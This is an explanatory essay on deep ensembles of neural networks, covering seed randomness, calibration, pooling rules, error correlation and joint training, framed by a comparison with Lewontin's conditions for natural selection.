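# Deep ensembles as populations without differential reproduction

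## Trained networks, ensembles and the conditions for natural selection

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks that engineers train separately on the same task. To get a prediction, they feed the same input to every network and average the outputs. The average is usually more accurate than a typical network's output, and disagreement among the networks gives some warning that a prediction may be unreliable.

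A deep ensemble is much like a biological population in that its members differ and some perform better than others. But in a biological population, successful variants tend to leave more copies of themselves, which changes the population's make-up over generations. A deep ensemble has no such process. This difference matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because a process that copies successful networks can spread whatever trait made them successful, whether or not anyone wanted it.

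### Training and seeds

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, means adjusting the weights until the function turns inputs into the required outputs. The loss measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and gradient descent lowers it step by step. At each step, it computes a slope for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased, and moves the weight a little in the opposite direction: new weight = old weight − η × slope, where η (the learning rate) sets the size of the step. Take a network with a single weight w that outputs w times its input. With w = 1, an input of 2 and a right answer of 6, the output is 2 and the loss, measured as squared error, is 16. The slope is −16, so a step with η = 0.05 raises w to 1.8, which brings the output to 3.6 and the loss down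 to 5.76. *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (2025) describes gradient descent with two weights as a walk downhill on a surface whose height is the loss. Real networks can have billions of weights, and most training estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent.

This procedure is random in at least two ways, because the weights start as small random numbers and the training examples arrive in random order. A computer draws both from a pseudo-random number generator, whose whole output depends on one starting number, the seed. Changing only the seed produces a different network. *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026) separates the two effects by using one seed for the starting weights and another for which examples share a batch and the order of the batches. Some procedures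 have further sources of randomness. The image generators in *The FID Lottery* (2026) also use new random noise at every training step, and this noise affected measured image quality more than either the starting weights or the order of the data did.

Networks trained with different random seeds can perform alike on familiar data and very differently on unfamiliar data. In the experiments of *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), neither the starting weights nor the data order affected accuracy on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, a plurality of the models showed differences in accuracy of at least 10%, and the largest difference exceeded 90%. Fixing the seed does not guarantee identical networks, either. *The FID Lottery* reports 24 retrainings with every random draw held constant, in which tiny rounding differences between processors still caused the final weights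 to differ by about 5–6% of their overall size. The deliberate random draws, however, accounted for most of the variation in image quality.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, put this randomness to use. They trained M networks, the members of the ensemble, in parallel from different random starting weights, with no interaction between them, and gave every member an equal say:

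p(y | x) = [p₁(y | x) + p₂(y | x) + … + p_M(y | x)] / M

Here p₁(y | x) is the probability that member 1 assigns to the answer y for the input x, and so on; their suggested default was M = 5. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *JUCAL* that the members are independent only given the training data. All the members learn from the same examples, so a batch of wrongly labelled photographs would affect every member.

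### Calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

An image-classifying network outputs a probability for each possible label, and the highest is its confidence. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the standard example in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. A network is perfectly calibrated if P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1.

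Calibration is different from accuracy. A classifier that labels 90 out of 100 images correctly but assigns 99% confidence to every label is accurate but overconfident. Another that labels only 70 correctly and assigns 70% confidence to every label is perfectly calibrated but not very useful, because its confidence doesn't help identify which 30 labels are wrong. Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of 2017 were more accurate than those of earlier decades but tended to be overconfident.

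Recent results for language models show a similar gap, though less clearly than their headline suggests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. It used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability that the answer is right, y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and reports 25% each time can expect a score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The researchers stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but it and the leader, Claude Opus 4.6, both scored 0.103 to three decimal places, so their ranking matters little. The human volunteer is a better example, scoring 0.105 with only 70.5% of answers correct, against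 82.7% for the Gemini model. To come so close with so many more wrong answers, the volunteer must have had a better idea of which answers were doubtful.

A predicted probability of 50% can reflect different kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the process itself. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, whose toss nobody can predict with more than 50% confidence, however many tosses they have studied. A network may also output 50% because its training data contained too few relevant examples. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's ignorance and can be reduced with more data.

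An ensemble offers a way to tell noise from ignorance. Heiss and colleagues compare it to consulting several doctors. If all of them say the case is too unclear to diagnose, the case itself is probably ambiguous, whereas firm but contradictory diagnoses indicate gaps in the doctors' knowledge. Similarly, four ensemble members might all output 0.5, or two might output 0.99 and two 0.01. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so the disagreement is visible only in the individual outputs.

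Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the division between noise and ignorance a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the model and the information it receives. Heiss and colleagues describe a model that predicts from price and floor area alone whether a house will sell within a month. Some houses with the same price and area sell in that time and others don't, and with only those two inputs the difference appears to be pure noise. Adding location as an input removes much of that noise.

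### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule states how a probability should change when evidence comes in. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The posterior equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by the overall probability of the evidence, so a hypothesis becomes more probable when the evidence is more likely under that hypothesis than it is overall.

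The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) uses real figures to calculate the probability that a randomly chosen American who was alive on 1 January 2000 died during that year. About 2.4 million of the country's 275 million people died, so the prior probability is 0.87%. If we then learn that the person was at least 75 years old, the probability rises. Of those who died, 57% were at least 75, compared with only 6% of the whole population. People who died were thus more than nine times as likely to be in this age group as Americans in general, which gives a posterior probability of 8.2%.

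For a neural network, the hypothesis is a complete setting of the weights, w, and the evidence is the training data, D. Bayes' rule is then P(w | D) = P(D | w) × P(w) / P(D), and the posterior spreads probability over all the networks that the weights could describe. A broad posterior means that many different networks remain plausible given the data, which is why Gillis and Trappenberg identify it with epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly except for the simplest networks. An ensemble supplies a handful of networks that all fit the data, and much of the interest in ensembles comes from the idea that they might stand in for the posterior.

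### Lewontin's conditions

The core of Darwin's theory of natural selection does not depend on genes, or even on organisms. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gives perhaps its most cited statement, in three conditions: individuals in a population must vary in form, physiology or behaviour; variants must differ in fitness, meaning their rates of survival and reproduction; and fitness must be heritable, so that parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who do so too.

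The heredity condition should require only that the trait be heritable, whether or not fitness is. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, imagines a generation in which tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height is heritable. The next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects anyone's reproductive success. Lewontin's later version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* presents alongside the original, requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals. Philosophers have found counterexamples to both versions, but variation, heredity and differences in fitness remain the usual starting point.

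Differential reproduction connects the three. It occurs when some variants leave more copies than others because of how they differ. It does not require competition for scarce resources. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and the faster-dividing strain makes up a growing share of the total.

The peppered moth is an example of natural selection in the wild. It has a pale form and a dark form, determined by a single gene. Dark moths became common in Britain when soot blackened the bark they rest on, and have become rare since 1970 as the bark has become cleaner. To test whether birds were responsible, Michael Majerus released 4,864 moths in a garden near Cambridge over six years and presumed that any missing four hours after sunrise had been eaten. Cook, Grant and colleagues analysed his results after he died, in *Selective bird predation on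 the peppered moth* (2012). Of the 342 dark moths, 100 (29%) disappeared, compared with 963 of the 4,522 pale ones (21%). Allowing for differences between years, the team estimated that a dark moth's chance of surviving a day was 91% of a pale moth's, with an uncertainty range of 84% to 97%. Because the moths live for several days, this disadvantage accumulates, and dark moths leave fewer offspring. The offspring inherit their parents' genes for colour, and the dark share of the local population fell from 12% in 2001 to 1% in 2007.

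### The ensemble against the conditions

The members of a deep ensemble have different parameters and can behave differently, especially on unfamiliar inputs. They also differ in success, and anyone can rank them by their scores on examples held back from training. But the ranking has no effect on which members exist. Nobody copies the best member or removes the worst, and each of the M members has a weight of 1/M in the average whatever its score. Shuffling the scores among five members would leave the same five networks in the ensemble. Because fitness concerns survival and reproduction, the members do not differ in fitness even though their scores differ.

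Heredity is missing too, since no member descends from another. If an engineer trains a sixth network with a new seed, it will resemble the other five because it shares their recipe and data, but there is no reason for it to resemble the best of them more than the worst. The biologist John Endler's definition of natural selection, quoted by Godfrey-Smith, requires the likeness between parents and offspring to be at least partly independent of a shared environment. Ensemble members don't meet this condition because they share an environment but have no parents.

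Lewontin discusses a close natural parallel. He reports a view of life's origin in which the first complex organic molecules formed through chemical reactions, without existing molecules serving as templates. The molecules were numerous and varied, but without reproduction or heredity, natural selection could not begin.

Gradient descent improves each network individually by lowering its loss, much as an animal learns during its life. This is not selection among the networks, because a member whose loss falls does not gain a larger share of the ensemble, and no member is removed.

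A better objection is that selection may have happened before the ensemble existed. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, built ensembles of language models whose members differed only in their seed. But first they searched over settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and kept those that gave the lowest loss. This search selected among training recipes, which shaped all the members alike and did not affect the comparison between them. An engineer who discards a member because it scored badly does select among the members, though whether removal without reproduction counts as natural selection is disputed.

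A plain deep ensemble keeps every member and counts them all equally, so no variant becomes more common relative to another. It is therefore a population without selection among its members.

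## How members are trained, why they differ and why averaging helps

### The training procedure

The method of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues adds little to ordinary training. Each member starts from its own random weights and trains on the whole dataset in its own random order. The method requires a particular kind of loss and averages the members' predictions with equal weight.

The loss has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning that a network minimises its expected loss only by outputting the true probabilities. Suppose that 70% of the photographs containing a certain blurry shape show a cat and 30% show a dog. The log loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label, so always outputting 70% for "cat" gives an expected loss of 0.611. Outputting 90% raises this to 0.765, and outputting 50% raises it to 0.693. A loss without this property can encourage overconfidence.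 If the loss were 1 − p, for example, outputting 100% would give a lower expected loss (0.30) than outputting 70% (0.42). Engineers already train most classifiers with the log loss, and the Brier score is also proper, so they seldom have to change anything to meet this requirement.

To predict a number, such as a temperature, each network outputs an estimate and a variance, which indicates how far off the estimate is likely to be. The variance of the pooled prediction is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their estimates. If two members predict 10 and 14 degrees, each with a variance of 1, the pooled estimate is 12 and the pooled variance is 1 + 4 = 5, 4 of which comes from the members' disagreement.

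Bootstrap sampling, also known as bagging, is an older way of making members differ. For each member, the engineer draws N examples at random from a dataset of N, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some examples are therefore drawn several times, while some are never drawn. The chance that a particular example is never drawn is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37% when N is large, so each member learns from only about 63% of the distinct examples.

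Training each member on a bootstrap sample makes sense for methods that always give the same result on the same data, because their members would otherwise be identical. Random starting weights are enough to lead neural networks to different solutions, so for them the bootstrap mostly reduces the number of distinct training examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made performance worse in their experiments, while random starting weights and shuffling worked well without it. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) also describes resampling as often harmful for deep networks.

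The main drawback of the recipe is that M networks need M times the computation and storage of one. Gillis and Trappenberg report that ensembles commonly have five members and that adding more brings diminishing returns.

### Two ways of pooling and Jensen's inequality

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues average the members' probabilities, which gives the arithmetic pool. The geometric pool averages the logarithms of the probabilities, converts the results back, and rescales them so they add up to 1. This is equivalent to averaging the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Kim and colleagues pooled their language models this way.

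Take three members that must choose between two labels, and suppose they give the true one probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3.

| | Probability of the true label | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| Member 2 | 0.6 | 0.511 |
| Member 3 | 0.3 | 1.204 |
| Average of the three losses | | 0.607 |
| Arithmetic pool | 0.6 | 0.511 |
| Geometric pool | 0.642 | 0.443 |

Both pools have a lower loss than the members have on average. For the arithmetic pool, the reason is Jensen's inequality. The log loss is convex: its curve drops steeply near p = 0 and flattens out towards p = 1, so a straight line between any two points on the curve lies above it. The loss at the average probability therefore can't exceed the average of the losses:

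−ln[(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M) / M] ≤ (−ln p₁ − ln p₂ − … − ln p_M) / M

The two sides are equal only if all the members give the true label the same probability. Since the inequality holds for each input, it also holds for the average over any dataset. The Brier score is also convex, so the same guarantee applies to it.

The geometric pool gets its advantage from rescaling. The geometric mean of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 is 0.545, and its log loss is 0.607, which equals the members' average log loss. For the wrong label, the members' probabilities are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, with a geometric mean of 0.304. The two means add up to 0.849, and dividing by this total raises the true label's probability from 0.545 to 0.642. Whenever the members disagree, the total is less than 1, so rescaling reduces the log loss.

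The geometric pool had the lower loss in this example, but it does badly when one member is confidently wrong. If the three members assign the true label probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, the arithmetic pool gives it 0.60, for a loss of 0.51. The geometric pool gives it 0.30, for a loss of 1.20, because a single probability near zero makes the product small.

The gap between the members' average loss and the pooled loss is the spread, also known as the Jensen gap. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, use it as their measure of disagreement, since it is zero when the members all make the same prediction and grows as they diverge. Rearranging the definition gives

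pooled loss = average loss of the members − spread

In the example, the spread is 0.096 for the arithmetic pool and 0.164 for the geometric pool. An ensemble can thus improve through better members or more spread, and much of the research on ensembles concerns the trade-off between the two.

The guarantee compares the pool only with the average member, so a single member can still do better. On this input, member 1 has a loss of 0.105, which is lower than either pool's. The guarantee also doesn't apply to accuracy, because the share of correct labels is not a convex loss. If three members give the true label probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10, two of them are right, but the average is 0.37 and the ensemble picks the wrong label.

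### Correlated errors

How much averaging helps depends on whether the members make the same mistakes. Suppose that each member's error on a numerical prediction averages out to zero over many inputs and has variance s², and that the errors of any two members have correlation r. The sum of the M errors then has a variance made up of M terms of s² and M(M − 1) terms of rs², one for every ordered pair. Dividing by M² gives the variance of the average:

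s² × [r + (1 − r) / M]

With unrelated errors (r = 0), this is s²/M, which approaches zero as members are added. With identical errors (r = 1), it stays at s² however many members there are. If r = 0.6, five members reduce the variance to 0.68s², and no number of members could reduce it below 0.6s². Five members therefore achieve 0.32s² of the possible 0.40s² reduction, so adding a sixth or a tenth makes little difference.

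The remaining part, rs², is the error that members share. Reducing it requires members whose errors are less alike or smaller. If all the members also tend to guess too high, the square of that common bias adds to the error, and averaging doesn't reduce it either. Shared error is also hard to notice, because members that make the same mistake don't disagree. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for slow engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated members produce narrow uncertainty estimates even when their common prediction is inaccurate.

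In language models too, averaging removes only part of the loss. Kim and colleagues found that as they added members to an ensemble, its loss approached a limit, and the remaining gap shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of members. A single network with 300 million parameters had a loss of 3.57, and they estimated that an ensemble of infinitely many such networks would reach 3.34.

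### How different the members are

Networks trained with different seeds have the same architecture and learn from the same examples, so it isn't obvious that they should differ in any useful way. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared such networks in two ways. In weight space, they treated each network's weights as one long list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity between two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In prediction space, they counted how often two networks chose different labels for the same image.

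Snapshots from a single training run had similar weights and made similar predictions. Networks from different random starts had weight vectors almost at right angles, and their predictions differed far more than those of snapshots from one run. The difference in predictions is more important than the difference in weights. Shuffling a network's hidden units, along with their connections, can produce a very different list of weights that computes exactly the same function, so distance in weight space is poor evidence that two networks behave differently.

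Fort and colleagues also tried to get variety from a single trained network, for example by switching off some of its units at random or moving its weights in random directions. The resulting networks could lie far from the original in weight space, but their predictions stayed close to the original's. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks, and then tested them on unfamiliar images of house numbers. On a measure of divergence that is zero for identical predictions, independently trained networks scored 0.384, snapshots from one run scored 0.153, and variants made by adding random noise to each weight separately, in proportion to how much it had varied late in training, scored 0.034.

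Two classifiers that each label 90% of images correctly, with ten possible labels and unrelated errors, would disagree on about 19% of the images. Fort and colleagues calculated this kind of upper limit on disagreement for their networks. The independently trained networks came closest to the limit but did not reach it. In terms of the variance formula, their errors were still correlated.

Starting weights and data order both contribute to the differences between members. Fort and colleagues found that starting weights mattered more, although shuffling the data added more variety at higher learning rates. Kim and colleagues found that varying either one alone gave most of the benefit of an ensemble. These findings are compatible because either source can produce useful differences even if one has a stronger effect.

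Kim and colleagues credit Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li with one theory of why the differences are useful. In this theory, many things can be recognised by more than one feature, as a car can by its wheels, windows or headlights. A single network tends to learn one feature that is good enough and neglect the rest. Networks with different seeds happen to settle on different features, so their average draws on more features than a single network does.

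#### Ensembles within one basin

Fort and colleagues attributed their results to the shape of the loss surface. They proposed that networks with different starting weights end up in different basins, and that each basin contains only similar functions. A basin is a region of weight space from which gradient descent runs down to the same low-loss solution or connected set of solutions. In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) tested whether a good ensemble needs members from several basins. They counted networks as sharing a basin if a blend of their weights was about as accurate as the networks themselves. Members of an ordinary deep ensemble did not share a basin by this test, since blending their weights lowered accuracy by 68 percentage points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories.

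To build an ensemble inside one basin, the researchers trained a single network partway, copied it, and finished training each copy with the data in a different order. Copies made after a certain point in training stay in the same basin. In another experiment, they trained each copy partly to imitate the outputs of an ordinary deep ensemble member from another basin. The table gives the accuracy of the ensembles for ResNet20, a small image-recognition network.

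| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member of the deep ensemble | 93.01% | 73.44% | 55.36% |
| Ensemble of copies from one basin | 94.17% | 75.92% | 59.83% |
| The same, with imitation of outside networks | 94.46% | 77.56% | 62.61% |
| Deep ensemble | 94.43% | 78.15% | 62.85% |

The copies nearly matched the deep ensemble on the easy task, but achieved only about half of its advantage over a single network on the two harder ones. Networks that share an ancestor, even an only partly trained one, thus seem to stay too similar to make the best ensemble.

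Imitation closed most of the gap. Lion and colleagues conclude that one basin contains networks diverse enough for a strong ensemble, but gradient descent does not readily find them on its own. The evidence was weaker for vision transformers, a different kind of image-recognition network. On CIFAR-100, imitation raised their accuracy from 57.8% to 58.7%, compared with 59.9% for the deep ensemble.

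The published figures also suggest that knowledge from other basins may have helped the single-basin ensemble largely by making each member better. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet copies trained by imitation averaged 75.3% individually, against 73.5% for the copies trained without it. Pooling added 2.2 points to the accuracy of the copies trained by imitation and 2.4 points to that of the others, compared with 4.7 points for the deep ensemble. So imitation narrowed the gap with the deep ensemble without increasing the gain from pooling. Lion and colleagues did check whether imitation improves any ensemble. When they applied it to an ordinary deep ensemble, the members improved by a similar amount but the pooled accuracy rose only from 78.15% to 78.42%. The knowledge from other basins therefore probably did help the single-basin ensemble.

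### Why the pool can beat every member

Deep ensembles tend to do better than all their members, as *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of ensembles for forecasting El Niño, points out. Jensen's inequality guarantees only that an ensemble beats its average member, but an engineer with five networks could use the best one instead. In *Agree to Disagree*, Wang and Wang (2025) try to explain why ensembles also beat their best member. They argue that the members' average loss has no practical meaning, and that an explanation should compare the ensemble with its best member.

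On any single input, the best member always does at least as well as the pool, because an average can't exceed the largest number that went into it. But the best member on one input may not be the best on the next. Suppose that three members face three inputs and take turns giving the true label 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3:

| | Input A | Input B | Input C | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.607 |
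| Member 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.607 |
| Member 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.607 |
| Arithmetic pool | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.511 |

Some member beats the pool on every input, but the pool beats every member over the three inputs together.

Wang and Wang found that real networks behave much like this. They trained 100 networks for each combination of ten network designs and three image datasets, 3,000 in all, and looked at the probabilities each network gave to the true labels across the whole test set. Two networks of the same design often gave different probabilities for the same image, but their overall distributions were nearly identical. One network might give 0.9 to the true label on about as many images as another, though not on the same images. For almost all of the 4,950 possible pairs among 100 networks of one design, a statistical test on 1,000 images found no significant difference between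 the two distributions. Wang and Wang call this distributional equivalence. On this view, training a member is like drawing at random from a single pool of possible networks that are equally good overall but make different mistakes.

Their account works better as a supplement to Jensen's inequality than as a replacement, which is how they present it. If all the members have the same distribution of outputs, they also have the same total loss, so the best member is no better than the average one. Jensen's inequality shows that the ensemble does at least as well as the average member when the loss is convex, so here it also does at least as well as the best. Their theorem assumes a convex loss too. The new and useful part is the evidence that members of the same design are about equally good.

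That evidence can also be used to predict what a large ensemble will achieve. For the Brier score on the true label, (1 − p)², Wang and Wang show that the expected loss of M members is the loss of an unlimited ensemble plus the average variance of the members' predictions divided by M. In the example, the members' average Brier score is 0.22. An unlimited ensemble's score can be estimated from two members, as 1 minus twice their average probability, plus the average product of their probabilities. Here that is 1 − 1.2 + 0.33 = 0.13. Averaging can remove the other 0.09, and three members should cut it to 0.03, for a total of 0.16, which is exactly the pool's score, (1 − 0.6)². In the experiments, estimates from pairs of real networks closely matched the measured scores of ensembles with up to 100 members.

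Wang and Wang observed distributional equivalence but say they don't know why it holds. They tested it on images of the same kind as the training data. It can fail on unfamiliar data. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* found that networks that differed only in their seed had very different accuracies on such data. One member may then be much better than the rest, and the pool may well do worse than that member.

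### What happens when training rewards disagreement

If spread lowers the pooled loss, training the members to disagree may help. It does for decision trees, which classify inputs by applying a series of simple tests. A random forest trains each tree on a bootstrap sample and considers only some of the input features at each step. This makes the individual trees worse but improves the forest, because the trees' errors are less alike.

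Abe and colleagues tested whether the same trade works for neural networks. They trained 574 ensembles on four image datasets, adding a term to the loss that either rewarded or penalised disagreement, and tried four versions of it. Most ensembles had four members. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks. Of the 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and did not significantly change 29%. It also reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a large dataset. Three networks trained in the ordinary way reached an accuracy of 71.5%, which fell to 71.1% with a moderate reward for disagreement and to 70.2% with a strong one.

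Penalising disagreement, by contrast, did little harm to ensembles of large networks. They performed as well as before or better in 74% of 149 cases, whereas ensembles of small networks got worse in 56% of 82 cases.

Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to how many predictions are already confident and correct. Suppose that four members all give the true label a probability of 0.99. The pooled loss is 0.010 and the spread is zero. They can only disagree if at least one of them becomes less sure. If one drops to 0.6, the spread rises to about 0.02, but the members' average loss rises by 0.125 and the pooled loss increases to 0.114. Large networks are confident and correct on most images, so disagreement can make many good predictions worse. Small networks are more often unsure or wrong, and in those cases disagreement can replace a shared mistake with different answers.

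Rewarding disagreement can do harm because it also affects inputs that the ensemble would otherwise get right, and there is no way to tell in advance which inputs those will be. Abe and colleagues looked at the test images on which the reward had increased disagreement the most and found that an ordinary ensemble would have classified most of them correctly.

Two further results support the explanation. Rewarding disagreement can help large networks that predict numbers, since one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. It harms classifiers less if their loss discourages extreme confidence. Some disagreement also does no harm. Combining different architectures of similar quality gave slightly better ensembles, but switching to stronger networks helped far more, even though stronger networks disagree less.

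Encouraging members to disagree has had mixed results in language models. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) trained the members one after another and rewarded each for departing from the ensemble's prediction. On unfamiliar text, these ensembles did not differ significantly from ones trained with random seeds alone. Kim and colleagues had more success indirectly, by training each member for more passes through the data and with a weaker penalty on large weights than would be best for a single network. The members overfitted more, but the estimated loss of an unlimited ensemble fell from 3.34 to 3.27. A possible reason is that the next word of a text is rarely certain, so language models make fewer of the confident, correct predictions that disagreement can only make worse.

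#### Training the ensemble as a whole

Another approach is to leave the balance to gradient descent by training the members jointly. Joint training directly minimises the pooled loss, which is what users of an ensemble care about, whereas ordinary training minimises each member's own loss. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on ImageNet with eight network architectures. Independent training was more accurate with all eight, by between 4 and 14 percentage points. Five ResNet-18 networks, for example, reached 68.1% with independent training and 62.7% with joint training.

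Joint training can lead to learner collusion, in which members' errors cancel out in the average even though each member predicts poorly. The term does not imply intent. Suppose the right answer is 10. Two members that both predict 10 have a pooled loss of zero, and so do two members that predict 0 and 20. In the second case each member has a squared error of 100, but the variance of their predictions is also 100 and cancels it out. Independent training would correct both members, whereas joint training leaves them unchanged because their average is already right. The errors may cancel on the training data but not on new data.

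Jeffares and colleagues looked for signs of this in ensembles that predict numbers from tables of data. They varied the objective gradually from independent to joint training. As it became fully joint, the spread among members rose sharply, often to well above the ensemble's squared error. Much of this spread was artificial, since subtracting each member's average difference from the ensemble's prediction typically removed around half of it without changing the pooled prediction. The jointly trained members also depended on one another. Removing some of them at random sharply increased the error, but did little harm after independent training. On image classification, jointly trained ensembles showed a larger gap between their loss on training data and on new data.

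Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*. They point out that the pooled loss equals the average loss minus the spread, so if members move apart without changing the pooled loss, their average loss rises by as much as the spread does. Joint training therefore gains nothing from inflating the spread. This is correct, but it doesn't refute the account of Jeffares and colleagues. Joint training doesn't penalise such movements either, so members can still drift apart in this way, and the experiments with removed members show that they did become dependent on one another.

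Özdogan and colleagues also report a case where a joint objective succeeds. They identify which speech sound a person heard from magnetic recordings of brain activity. The recordings are noisy, so they combine up to 100 of them for the same sound. In one method, they trained a network on single recordings and averaged its output probabilities afterwards. In the other, the joint method, they averaged the logits across the whole group during training and minimised the loss computed from that average. With groups of 100, the first method reached an accuracy of 11.3% and the joint method 64.1%. The joint method did best in six of the seven settings they tried, all except a task in which the person imagined saying digits.

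This shows that a joint objective can produce useful differences that carry over to new data. But unlike a deep ensemble, this setup uses a single network that processes all the recordings with the same weights. This limits collusion, because one "member" can't acquire a constant upward error that another cancels with a downward one. Any such error would appear in every output and survive the averaging. Separate networks trained jointly lack this protection. Independent training protects against collusion in a different way, by requiring each member to give good answers on its own.

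## What ensembles gain in calibration, uncertainty and accuracy

### Why averaging lowers confidence

Jensen's inequality guarantees that pooling improves on the average member's loss, but it guarantees nothing about calibration. Suppose three members classify a photograph. Two give "cat" a probability of 0.9, and the third gives "dog" 0.9. Each member's confidence is 0.9, but the average probability of "cat" is only (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.63. An ensemble is as confident as its average member if all members favour the same label, and less confident otherwise.

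An ensemble is less confident than its members and usually more accurate. When the members are overconfident, as image classifiers often are, this shrinks the gap between confidence and accuracy. But if the members are already calibrated, the same changes make the ensemble underconfident, meaning that its accuracy exceeds its confidence.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derive this for predictions with two possible outcomes. They take the average of (y − p)² − p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of an event and y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The first term is the Brier score, and the second is the Brier score to expect if the probabilities are accurate. The difference is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For an ensemble with equal weights,

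score of the ensemble = average score of the members − 2 × variance of the members' predictions

where the variance is an average over inputs. If every member is calibrated, the ensemble's score is negative as soon as any two members differ.

For example, suppose that it rains on half of all days and that two members each rely on a different clue. Each clue is correct 80% of the time, whether or not the other is. Each member predicts an 80% or 20% chance of rain, depending on its clue, and is perfectly calibrated. When both predict 80%, Bayes' rule puts the chance of rain at 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94%, but their average is still 80%, the same as the prediction from one clue alone.

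The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature τ above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. In the rain example, a temperature of 0.5 turns 80% into 94% and leaves 50% unchanged, so the ensemble becomes perfectly calibrated. Engineers choose the temperature that gives the lowest loss on held-out examples. Rahaman and Thiery recommend doing this after averaging, which they call pool-then-calibrate.

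Their results on CIFAR-100 show why the order matters. The table uses the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks as trained | 70.8% | 9.8 | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of these | 78.4% | 5.9 | 0.782 |
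| Single networks after temperature scaling | 70.8% | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of these | 78.4% | 13.2 | 0.859 |
| Pool-then-calibrate | 78.4% | 3.4 | 0.770 |

Pooling the networks as trained reduced the calibration error from 9.8 to 5.9 points, the kind of improvement ensembles are known for. Even this ensemble was underconfident on some images. The members' average confidence was at most 80.6% (their accuracy plus their calibration error), and the ensemble's can't have been higher. Since the ensemble's accuracy was 78.4%, it was overconfident by at most 2.2 points overall, so some of its 5.9-point error must come from underconfidence.

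Calibrating the members first gave the ensemble a much higher calibration error, 13.2 points, although its log loss was still lower than its members'. Such errors matter when people act on the probabilities. For example, if a hospital sends every diagnosis with less than 90% confidence to a specialist, an underconfident ensemble would make it refer too many patients.

Adding members can worsen calibration. In another experiment, Rahaman and Thiery used only 1,000 training images and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. The calibration error grew from 7.3 points for one network to 12.4 for four and 13.9 for fifteen, while the Brier score improved from 0.464 to 0.432. Fitting a temperature after pooling reduced the calibration error to about 3 points.

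More recent work supports this. The El Niño ensembles in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* were well calibrated, but almost all of their individual members were better calibrated. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* found that scaling with a shared temperature works about as well before averaging as after, provided that engineers choose the temperature to suit the pooled prediction. However, only scaling before averaging can change which label the ensemble predicts.

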